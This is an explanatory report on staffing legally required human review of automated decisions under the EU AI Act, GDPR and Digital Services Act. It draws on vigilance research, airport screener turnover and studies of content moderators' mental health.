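# Legally required human review of automated and AI decisions: can the jobs be staffed and sustained?

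## What the law asks of human reviewers, and how the job can fail

Petra is a hypothetical employee of a European bank who reviews loan applications that a computer program has scored and refused. She sees each refusal before the applicant does and can confirm or overturn it. On a normal day she gets about 200 refusals and spends seven hours at her desk, which leaves roughly two minutes for each.

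Petra's work is a form of human oversight, which means monitoring an automated system in use, with the ability to disregard, reverse or stop what it does. Many laws now require it. The people who do it have different job titles (moderator, investigator, caseworker, safety driver), but they are all reviewers because checking automated outputs is part of their job. Lawmakers who require oversight assume that someone like Petra will notice when the program is wrong, and will still notice in her third year. Whether she does depends on staffing and working conditions, and the two EU laws that matter most to her bank, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), contain little about either.

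### The AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. Its longest chapter covers high-risk systems, which are used for purposes such as hiring or credit and require human oversight under the Act. The European Commission estimates that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). These include programs that evaluate a person's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The Act splits the duties between the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Petra's bank is a deployer, and the software company that sold it the scoring program is the provider.

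The main oversight rules are in Article 14, whose current wording appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page as at 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The reviewer's job is therefore to catch what the other safeguards missed, which will often be rare errors. Paragraph 3 ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider must identify the oversight measures and can build them into the product or leave them for the deployer to carry out.

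Paragraph 4 comes closest to describing Petra's job. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to spot anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of their own possible tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias);
- interpret the output correctly;
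- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse what it produced;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

These requirements all concern what a reviewer must be able to do. Petra must be able to overturn a refusal, but paragraph 4 does not require her to open every file, and a bank could arguably comply with a reviewer who checks samples and monitors the totals.

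Paragraph 5 does require a check in every case, but only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in camera footage against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. (Whether a second checker catches more errors is an empirical question.) The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border agencies are obvious users of these systems, so the exception could exempt a large share of the cases the rule would otherwise cover.

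Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". For Petra, that would presumably mean she understands lending, has been taught how the program goes wrong, can overturn a refusal without a manager's permission, and has someone to ask about a hard case. How much the rule demands depends largely on the word "necessary", which the article does not define.

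None of this binds Petra's bank yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The main reason for the delay was that two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed an August 2025 deadline for technical standards. The standards are voluntary, but the Commission considered them important enough to wait for because they help companies understand what to do and help authorities know what to check.

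According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the requirements apply to a system that was on the EU market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. If Petra's bank bought its scoring program in 2026 and the design never changes much, the oversight duties might never apply to it. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if no one modifies them.

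The same amendment weakened a related duty on training. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI. They must now "take measures to support" that understanding, but under the new text on EUR-Lex they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26(2) still requires training for the people who do oversight, so Petra is in a slightly better position than her colleagues.

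### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must offer at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision.

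An organisation can therefore comply in two ways. It can involve a person in every decision, so that no decision is solely automated. Petra's job, as described, works this way. Or it can rely on the contract or consent exception, let the program decide alone, and provide a person on request.

Having a person review every decision covers all applicants, but the reviewer may barely look at each case. Reviewing decisions only on request greatly reduces the workload. Petra sees 1,000 refusals in a five-day week. If only applicants who asked for a person got one, and 3 in 100 asked, she would have 30 cases a week and more than an hour for each, so she could phone people and read their bank statements. But a wrong refusal would stand unless the applicant suspected a mistake and had the energy to complain, and there is no reason to think that the people who complain have the best grounds.

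A cursory human review may not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the lender's decision rested decisively on the automated score, even where an employee had the formal power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. Other courts and regulators have had to develop their own tests of real review, in disputes over drivers in Amsterdam and rules for recruiters in Colorado.

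Article 22 may change. In late 2025 the Commission proposed amending it as part of a larger package. Lawmakers separated the AI Act changes from that package to pass them before August 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The digital-rights campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. A company could call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if an employee could have made the same decision. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, seemed to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), but that was months before the Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament still had no position a few days later (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie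 re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). The 2016 wording remains the law until Parliament and the Council agree.

### What the texts leave open

Articles 14, 22 and 26 contain no numbers that would help a manager plan Petra's job. They set no maximum caseload, no minimum time per case, and no limit on how long a reviewer may work without a break or a change of task, though ordinary employment law limits her hours. They also have no rules on pay, how long people should stay in the job, or how much experience a team needs. A bank whose only reviewer was exhausted could still point to a person with training and authority.

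Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign competent people to oversight, but Article 26(3) preserves a deployer's freedom "to organise its own resources and activities" when it implements the provider's oversight measures. Companies may well do the minimum. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes teams that try to satisfy Article 26(2) by pointing to an organisational chart.

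Article 14 arguably implies a limit on caseloads. Its first paragraph requires that people can *effectively* oversee a system, and on this argument nobody can effectively examine a loan file in two minutes, so a caseload of 200 a day breaks the law. The argument is reasonable, and a court might accept it. But Article 14 binds the provider, who didn't set the caseload, and a bank could reply that most refusals are simple and that Petra may spend twenty minutes on a hard one if she spends twenty seconds on each of the rest. Because the text gives no figure, each side would need evidence about how reviewers perform at that pace. The guidelines that the Commission has to write on both articles could narrow the dispute, as could the missing standards.

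### Who has to deal with automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system says. Psychologists knew of it from aviation long before the AI Act. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, legal researchers at Oxford and Hagen, believe Article 14 of the Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they are critical of how it does so.

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of the bias, although the provider controls few of its causes. The psychological research they draw on traces the bias to tiredness, conscientiousness, training, accountability for the outcome, screen design, task complexity, workload and the people around the reviewer. The provider controls the screen and the manual, but in Petra's case the bank controls nearly everything else, including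 the 200 refusals a day, and any bias she has shows up there. The provider may treat its duty as a matter of notification and print a warning in the instructions, which would not make a tired reviewer any less tired.

Article 26 obliges deployers to provide competence, training, authority and support, all of which bear on the causes in that list, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles can plausibly be read together, so that deployers must also make reviewers aware of the bias to the extent that deployers control its causes. Against that reading, the legislators named the bias only in the other article, and the next paragraph of Article 26 preserves deployers' freedom to organise their resources.

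Article 14(3) also lets a provider identify measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26(1) obliges deployers to use the system according to its instructions. A provider could therefore write "no more than 60 files per reviewer per day" into the instructions, and the bank would have to take that limit into account. Many providers seem unlikely to do this, because a software company that tells customers to triple their review staff will lose sales to one that doesn't. So Laux and Ruschemeier are right about awareness, where the Act names only the provider, but somewhat less right about oversight as a whole, where the deployer has real but vaguely worded duties.

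Awareness is also hard to enforce because it is a state of mind. One bad decision doesn't prove that a reviewer lacked it, since it usually takes many decisions to show a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at what information the reviewers received and check the time stamps on their decisions. Article 26(6) helps a little by requiring deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Laux and Ruschemeier prefer to read Article 14 as requiring measures that demonstrably reduce the bias, and they want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

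They also warn about the opposite error, in which reviewers overturn good decisions. This might happen if a provider worried about automation bias designed its program to display warnings that its results could be wrong. Such mistakes harm the deployer and may also harm the people whose cases the reviewers get wrong.

The Act also has an exemption that depends on human review. Under Article 6(3)(c), a provider can treat a listed system as not high-risk if, among other conditions, it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Providers judge this for themselves, and no authority checks their judgment beforehand. As Laux and Ruschemeier point out, a person can over-rely on a system that was only meant to support them, and once a system is treated as not high-risk, Article 14 no longer applies to it.

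### Three ways the job can fail

Rubber-stamping means approving automated outputs without examining them enough to notice an error. It overlaps with automation bias, which means giving those outputs too much credit, but either can happen without the other. A reviewer might read a file carefully and still trust the score too much. She might also distrust the program completely but click "confirm" because 40 files are waiting, and training about bias wouldn't help with that.

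Burnout is exhaustion, detachment and a sense of ineffectiveness caused by chronic stress at work. Turnover is the share of staff who leave in a year, so a team of ten that loses three people has a turnover of 30%.

Each of these problems can bring on the others. Say Petra is one of ten reviewers who each check 200 files a day, and three of them leave. Until the bank replaces them, the other seven have about 286 files each, and the time for each file falls from two minutes to about a minute and a half. Some will start to skim. Others will try to keep up the old standard and wear themselves out, and a few of those will leave too. Their replacements have not yet seen enough files to know what the program's mistakes look like, so they have more reason to go along with it. Burnout also leads directly to skimming, because tiredness is one cause of automation bias and a detached reviewer has stopped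 caring whether the file is right. Skimming can lead back to burnout, because a reviewer who knows that her signature changes nothing, but expects to take the blame if a refusal turns out to be unlawful, has good reason to feel ineffective.

Rubber-stamping can also make the job easier. Reviewers who approve everything may be rested and content to stay, so low turnover is not evidence that anyone is reading the files. If managers see reviewers agree with the program 99% of the time, they may make the problem worse by deciding that the job needs fewer people.

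### Measuring whether errors get caught

Suppose the bank gives Petra a second program to flag refusals that look mistaken. Of the 1,000 refusals in a week, 20 are mistakes, so the base rate, the share of all cases that have the fault, is 2%. The program flags 18 of the 20 mistakes, a detection rate of 90%. It also flags 98 of the 980 sound refusals, a false-alarm rate of 10%.

That sounds like a decent program. But Petra now has 116 flags to look at, and only 18 of them are right. The share of a system's alerts that turn out to be right is its positive predictive value, and here it is 18 ÷ 116, or about 16%. Roughly five flags in six waste her time. In general, with detection rate *D*, false-alarm rate *F* and base rate *B*:

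positive predictive value = (*D* × *B*) ÷ (*D* × *B* + *F* × (1 − *B*))

The positive predictive value is low mainly because few of the refusals are mistakes. If 200 of the 1,000 refusals were mistakes, the same program with the same two error rates would produce 180 correct flags and 80 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 69%. When a lending program makes fewer mistakes, Petra's search for the remaining ones becomes duller and less rewarding.

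The same measures apply to Petra. If she confirms all 1,000 refusals without reading them, she is right 98% of the time, but her detection rate is zero. The override rate, the share of outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects, doesn't show how many mistakes she caught either. If she overturns 20 refusals, a rate of 2%, she may have found all 20 mistakes, or she may have picked 20 files at random and probably caught none.

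To tell these apart, somebody has to know which refusals were mistakes, and that can be hard. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring. A provider promises that its program will select applicants from every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. The program then picks four of ten men and three of ten women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's rule, though one more woman would have made the rates equal. The employer may still look at the same candidates and judge the result fair, and EU discrimination law relies less on such ratios than on context. Petra's bank has a further difficulty. It can see which borrowers failed to repay, but not whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid, so most of the wrong refusals she confirms will never be discovered.

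## Evidence from surveillance, baggage screening and control rooms

People had jobs watching radar sets, X-ray screens or walls of monitors for rare events long before anyone reviewed the output of a lending program. Psychologists began studying these workers during the Second World War, and labour economists later studied why so many of them quit.

### Mackworth's clock

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching a screen for blips. They had extensive training and good reason to care, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of a National Academies book on tank crews.

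Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job. Air force observers spent up to two hours watching a clock hand that moved in equal steps and reporting each time it jumped two steps instead of one. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly until the end. Later experimenters found the same decline in detection of rare signals in many other tasks and called it the vigilance decrement. The decline was typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

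Mackworth recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes. EU aviation law has a similar rule, which requires baggage screeners to take a break from the screen every 20 to 30 minutes (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*).

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call during the watch, or telling people how well they were doing reduced or removed it. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. That is a bad sign for the AI Act's requirement that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, though warning people about trusting a program too much is not quite the same as telling them to concentrate.

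Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Watchers may lose sensitivity, so that a double jump becomes harder to tell from a single one. They may instead become more cautious, wanting stronger evidence before they report a signal because signals have turned out to be rare. Or they may look away and daydream part of the time. Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute to 1963, when two research teams published opposite answers. *Vigilance and Target Detection* mostly supports the caution explanation and limits true losses of sensitivity to very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast stream of events.

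This difference affects how a bank would respond. Rest should help if Petra is losing sensitivity. But if she has become reluctant to overturn refusals because the program has nearly always been right, she is responding sensibly to her experience, and a break won't change how often the program is right.

### Watching is hard work

Watching for rare signals is mentally demanding and stressful, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews concluded in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), after reviewing studies of task type, mental workload, brain activity and stress. Many psychologists had previously blamed understimulation for the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time. People who did vigilance tasks became less engaged and more distressed, and harder tasks caused larger changes. Grier and colleagues (2003) had already described earlier evidence that such tasks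 impose a substantial workload. They thought this evidence fitted the idea that watchers run short of mental resources rather than become drowsy.

Petra's bank therefore shouldn't assume that a day of routine files is restful. The experiments are much weaker evidence about whether she will stay in the job for three years, because they measured distress over a single session, and people can put up with a tiring task for years if the rest of the job suits them.

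### The low-prevalence effect

People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, regardless of how long they have been looking. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported this low-prevalence effect in 2005 in experiments on visual search, where people look through pictures and decide whether each one contains a target. In the standard version of this task, the target is present half the time, but in North American breast screening, three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

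*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, drawing on the 2005 experiments and two later studies, reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of pictures or fewer. Cox (2026) summarises the usual explanation in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. When targets are rare, people make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms, which suggests that they demand more evidence before they say "yes". They also give up sooner on pictures where they have found nothing.

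Researchers collected a much larger set of searches from a phone game about airport scanning. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A mistake as rare as the game's rarest items would appear in one or two of Petra's files a week at most. She might be good at spotting a common fault, such as an outdated address, and still miss the unusual ones.

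Professionals, who have more at stake than players of a game, show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, half of them with cancer. The hospital's experts had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than the six radiologists did in that session.

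Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce this effect. Only one, bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, increased the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. Making people respond more slowly didn't work, so a legal minimum review time, such as five minutes per file, might achieve less than its supporters hope. Having two people search together didn't work either, though the AI Act's rule on biometric matches is somewhat different because its two checkers work separately.

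A more accurate program can leave fewer people wronged even if its reviewers miss a larger share of its mistakes. Suppose Petra reviews 1,000 refusals. If 200 are wrong and she misses 10% of those, 20 wrong refusals get through. If only 20 are wrong and she misses 40%, 8 get through. But she catches 180 mistakes in the first case and only 12 in the second, so the bank gets far less protection for the same salary.

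### Pay and turnover among airport screeners

Turnover among screeners at 19 large US airports averaged 126% in the year to April 1999, according to *Aviation Security* (2000), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. A rate above 100% means that more people left during the year than there were jobs. At one airport the rate was 416%. At another, the screening companies trained 993 people over about a year and still employed 142 of them at the end.

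The regulator and the industry blamed turnover among screeners on low wages, poor benefits and the daily stress of the job. Screeners often earned less than staff at the airport's fast-food restaurants. Few stayed long enough to become good at the work, and GAO cites a study in which about 90% of the screeners at any checkpoint had less than six months' experience.

San Francisco's airport then changed the conditions while the task stayed much the same. From April 2000 it required employers to pay higher wages, provide health benefits and paid leave (or a higher wage instead), and meet stricter training standards. Reich, Hall and Jacobs (2003), in *Living Wages and Economic Performance*, surveyed employers about the period before and after:

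| Job | Average hourly pay, April 2000 | Average hourly pay, June 2001 | Annual turnover, April 2000 | Annual turnover, June 2001 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Screener | $6.45 | $10.00 | 94.7% | 18.7% |
| Baggage and ramp worker | $10.50 | $12.40 | 36.9% | 27.8% |
| Customer service agent | $10.30 | $12.00 | 36.2% | 34.6% |
| Cabin cleaner | $9.95 | $11.45 | 16.3% | 9.2% |

The new conditions probably explain much of the fall in turnover among screeners. The local economy started to weaken in late 2000, which would have made people slower to quit, but turnover among customer service agents at the same airport hardly changed. Pay alone may not explain the fall, because benefits, training and union rules changed at around the same time.

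The federal government later took over screening at most US airports, and attrition among officers there also fell after a pay rise in 2023. Kelley (2026), who testified to Congress for the screeners' union AFGE, put annual attrition at 17.1% in 2022 and 8.6% in 2024. The employer, TSA (2025), reports a decrease of 7.3% over the same period, presumably meaning percentage points, which would be close to the union's figure. The union credits both the pay rise and a new contract, but it signed the contract only in May 2024. Kelley also warned that the government was reversing the gains.

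It is less certain whether screeners who stay also find more weapons. Reich and colleagues compared large US airports and found that, for a given number of passengers, airports detected about 0.6 fewer security breaches over two years for each extra percentage point of turnover. The result was significant only at the 90% level. The comparison also relies on the assumption that passengers tried to bring forbidden items through at the same rate everywhere, and the data include breaches away from the checkpoints. It is reasonable to expect experience to help, but this comparison is weak evidence that it does.

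### Camera rooms and process control rooms

A camera operator has to divide attention between screens and can't control the pace of events on the street. Experiments with several displays have produced conflicting results about how many screens one person can handle. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that when people watched three displays at once, detection declined from the first signal. In other experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and showed little or no decline, but they missed signals throughout. Steady performance over a shift can therefore mean that the operator was missing signals from the start. These were laboratory tasks, and they don't establish a safe number of screens for a real camera room.

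In a chemical plant or power station, automatic controls run most of the process and the operator waits for a malfunction. Hours may pass with nothing to do, and then one fault can set off many alarms at once. The laboratory findings apply best to the quiet hours. People detect signals more slowly and less accurately when the signals come at irregular intervals, and people who first practise with frequent signals detect them better afterwards, even when signals become rare. An operator whose plant seldom fails gets irregular signals and little practice at detecting them.

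During a flood of alarms the operator has the opposite problem, because the signals are obvious but there are too many to deal with. Alert fatigue, a declining response to warnings after many false or useless ones, is a closer comparison than Mackworth's clock, and is familiar to hospital staff who answer sepsis alerts.

### How much applies to a desk reviewer

Petra's files stay on her screen until she decides, whereas the double jump of Mackworth's clock lasted only a moment and the observers could not control when the next one came. That difference alone might stop detection from falling after half an hour.

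Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested this with 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The experts set their own pace and chose their own breaks. They read up to 200 cases in a row, which is Petra's daily load, and took a median of 36 seconds over each. The share of cancers they found did not fall. They sent 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% at the 200th case, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. In part of the trial, two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and both showed the same trend, so easier cases at the end of a batch can't explain the trend.

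The result is less reassuring for Petra for two reasons. The experts could stop when they felt their attention slipping, so the data show how people perform when they choose to continue. Petra has a quota and can't stop so freely. Also, in a similar study of 148 radiologists in Norway, detected cancers did fall slightly, by 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think readers in both countries became more reluctant to raise an alarm as they went on, and that this led to more missed cancers in Norway than in the other country. A reviewer who became more reluctant in the same way would overturn fewer refusals late in the day, and would leave in place some that she ought to overturn.

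Pace seems to matter too. In an airport study, screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes detected as many simulated weapons as those who worked for 20, but detection declined over time when bags came quickly. The half-hour rule probably shouldn't be applied unchanged to review work, but a bank that keeps raising its reviewers' daily quota may recreate the conditions in which the rule holds.

The low-prevalence effect should transfer better. It appears among radiologists even though their images stay on the screen, so having time to look doesn't remove it. But finding a wrongly refused loan may require Petra to work out that a payslip contradicts a score, which is a different skill from spotting a tumour in an image, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

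Lack of feedback is probably a bigger problem for Petra than for the people in these studies. Mackworth's observers did better when they were told how they were doing, and the cancer registry informs English screening centres of many cancers that their experts missed. Petra's bank has no similar source of information about the applicants it refused. Low control should also be a problem for her, though the evidence is weaker. Baggage screeners reported more engagement when they could decide when to stop.

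Field data can only partly separate the effects of the task from those of working conditions. The San Francisco data come closest. Turnover there fell by four-fifths while screeners were still searching bags for weapons, so the dullness of searching for rare items can't by itself explain annual turnover of 95%. Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret because training, pay, procedures and the organization responsible for screening also differed. GAO visited five countries where screener turnover was about 50% or less, and screeners from one of them found test objects at more than twice the US rate.

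The effect of status is even harder to isolate. The English mammogram readers were qualified specialists who had to read at least 5,000 cases a year, and they may have kept their standards up because of the images, their profession, the freedom to take breaks or a wish to find cancer. The turnover figures from San Francisco and TSA also aren't broken down by shift, so they can't show how many screeners left because of early starts or night shifts.

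## Content moderators: psychological harm, turnover and lawsuits

Content moderators decide whether posts, pictures and videos break a platform's rules. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2024) reports that technology companies rely on hundreds of thousands of people for this kind of work. Like Petra, moderators often review material that a program has flagged, but instead of payslips they may see films of murder or child abuse.

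### Queues, targets and contractors

A post usually reaches a moderator after a user reports it or a program flags it. Software puts these posts into a queue, and the moderator decides whether each one breaks a rule. A decision usually takes 10 to 30 seconds, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025).

Daily quotas range from 100 to 1,000 items, depending on the platform and the material. Gonzalez and Matias describe a platform that expected moderators to review 900 videos a day at 15 seconds each. Moderators on another platform had 55 seconds per item and reportedly got through 500 to 1,000 in a shift. At that pace, 1,000 items would take more than 15 hours, so anyone who reached that number must have worked much faster. Petra's two minutes seem generous by comparison, but a loan file takes longer to read than most posts.

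Managers also track accuracy and "utilisation", the share of the shift in which a moderator is active in the system. For *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed a TikTok moderator whom they call Bogale. If he finished his 20 videos before the hour was up, he kept refreshing the empty queue, because management sent letters to people whose utilisation rate fell too low. A bank that measured Petra this way would learn how long she was active in the system, but not whether she had read the files.

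Platforms often buy this labour from outsourcing companies. Facebook hired one, Sama, in early 2019 to moderate posts from sub-Saharan Africa, and Sama recruited people across the region and moved them to Nairobi. Under such contracts, the platform writes the rules for posts, while the contractor controls breaks, rosters and employment contracts. A moderator called Tanisha told Abdelkadir and colleagues that the platform's training always emphasised wellness, but the job was "just working, working, working". The AI Act divides responsibility between provider and deployer in a similar way, and this division can fail similarly.

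### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, allows a program to remove a post without a person looking at it. But if a user complains about the decision, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, and not by automated means alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up.

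This resembles the GDPR's option of providing a person on request and has the same weakness, because a wrongful removal stands unless somebody complains. A platform could also argue that staff who check a sample of complaints are providing "supervision" of the rest, although that would be hard to reconcile with the ban on purely automated decisions. Article 20 sets no caseload and no minimum time per complaint.

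The Act requires more of the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 42, they must publish every six months how many moderators they assign to each official EU language, along with those moderators' qualifications, training and support. Petra's bank has no duty to publish the size of its review team. But Article 42 doesn't require platforms to report how many items each moderator handled, how many moderators fell ill or how many left, so a platform could replace its whole Polish-language team every year and still report the same number.

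### Questionnaires and clinical interviews

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful study of moderators' mental health discussed here, because it used clinical interviews as well as questionnaires. Microsoft funded the work but, according to the researchers, had no role in the design or analysis.

The researchers surveyed 166 moderators who worked for contractors abroad, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. These moderators worked about 33 hours a week and spent three hours a day on distressing material. Two-thirds dealt with child abuse. Around Seattle, the researchers also recruited 19 moderators, and 26 data labellers or technology support workers whose hours and incomes were similar to the moderators' but who didn't expect to see anything distressing.

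Everyone filled in standard questionnaires, on which a score above a cut-off means that a disorder is probable. The Seattle group also had clinical interviews with trained interviewers, which are a better way to tell whether somebody has a disorder. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) involves unwanted memories of a trauma, avoidance of reminders, low mood and constant alertness.

| Result | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison group (26) |
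|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | – | 5.3% | 0% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | – | 15.8% | 0% |

Gauthier and colleagues also give a PTSD rate of 47.8% for the international moderators, which is 43 of the 90 who reported the kind of trauma the diagnosis requires. Those 43 are 25.9% of all 166 international moderators, which is the rate in the table.

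Five of the 19 US moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off on the questionnaires, but interviewers diagnosed PTSD in only one. The interview findings on depression are more worrying. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, and nobody in the comparison group did. The researchers report this as a risk eight times as high, but that ratio is unreliable because one group had no cases. Eleven of the 19 moderators had experienced major depression at some point in their lives, compared with seven of the 26 people in the comparison group. Nobody assessed the moderators before they started the job, so some of their episodes may have come earlier.

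The gap in the severity of PTSD symptoms was also very large, but it probably deserves less weight than its size suggests. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. American diagnostic rules count repeated exposure to horrific material at work as a qualifying trauma, so all 19 moderators qualified, but only one of the 26 people in the comparison group did. The other 25 seem to have been averaged in as zeros, whatever symptoms they had.

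Three months later, the gap in PTSD severity remained, and one moderator still met the criteria for the disorder. The groups no longer differed significantly in depression or physical symptoms. With 45 people, it is hard to tell a real recovery from chance.

### Exposure, culture and coping

Gauthier and colleagues found that the number of hours a day moderators spent on distressing content did not predict PTSD or depression in either sample. This is weak evidence that exposure is harmless. Most of these moderators spent about four hours a day or less on such material, perhaps because their employers had capped it, and it is hard to detect the effect of something that hardly varies.

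The researchers asked moderators how far they agreed with statements about workplace culture, such as "Wellness is part of my company's culture". Those who gave lower ratings were more depressed in both samples, but they did not have worse PTSD. Low ratings did not predict depression three months later, and the link with depression may exist because depressed people judge their employer more harshly.

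Frequent negative thoughts, stress and avoidant coping (such as drinking or giving up on a problem) were better predictors. People who had more negative thoughts and relied more on avoidance at the start had worse PTSD and depression at the follow-up. This link must be partly circular, since thinking of oneself as a loser is close to a symptom of depression. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the organisation and how people cope matter as well as exposure. Their results fit that conclusion, but support the part about coping better than the part about the organisation.

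Spence and DeMarco did find more distress among moderators who encountered distressing content more often. They surveyed moderators at one international entertainment company using the CORE-10, ten questions about the past week on which higher scores mean more distress. Moderators who encountered distressing content daily averaged 16.9, compared with 12.3 for those who encountered it less than once a month. This need not contradict Gauthier and colleagues, because the difference between daily and less than monthly exposure is much larger than the difference between two hours and four. But the survey asked about content that moderators *found* distressing, and those who are already struggling may find more content distressing.

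The company employed about 200 moderators and 160 of them responded, an unusually high response rate for this field. An earlier survey by Spence and others relied on anonymous online volunteers, and traumatised people may have been keener to take part. In that survey 34.6% had moderate to severe distress, compared with 24.4% in the company survey. The company figure is still high for working people who are mostly in their twenties and thirties.

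### Moderators in Africa

Abdelkadir and colleagues gave the same ten questions to 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries, and interviewed 15 of them. The scores were much worse:

| Group | People | Average CORE-10 score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spence and DeMarco, one company | 160 | 10.7 |
| African survey, current TikTok moderators | 44 | 17.2 |
| African survey, former TikTok moderators | 34 | 21.1 |
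| African survey, former Meta moderators | 49 | 25.9 |

A score above 20 indicates moderate to severe distress. Abdelkadir and colleagues conclude that African moderators are worse off than moderators elsewhere because their sample averaged 21.9 overall, compared with 10.7 in the company survey. They are probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the gap. Most of the African sample had left the work, while everyone in the company survey was still doing it. Comparing only people still in the job reduces the gap from about 11 points to 6.5. Abdelkadir and colleagues also recruited through flyers in moderators' online groups, which might attract people with a grievance.

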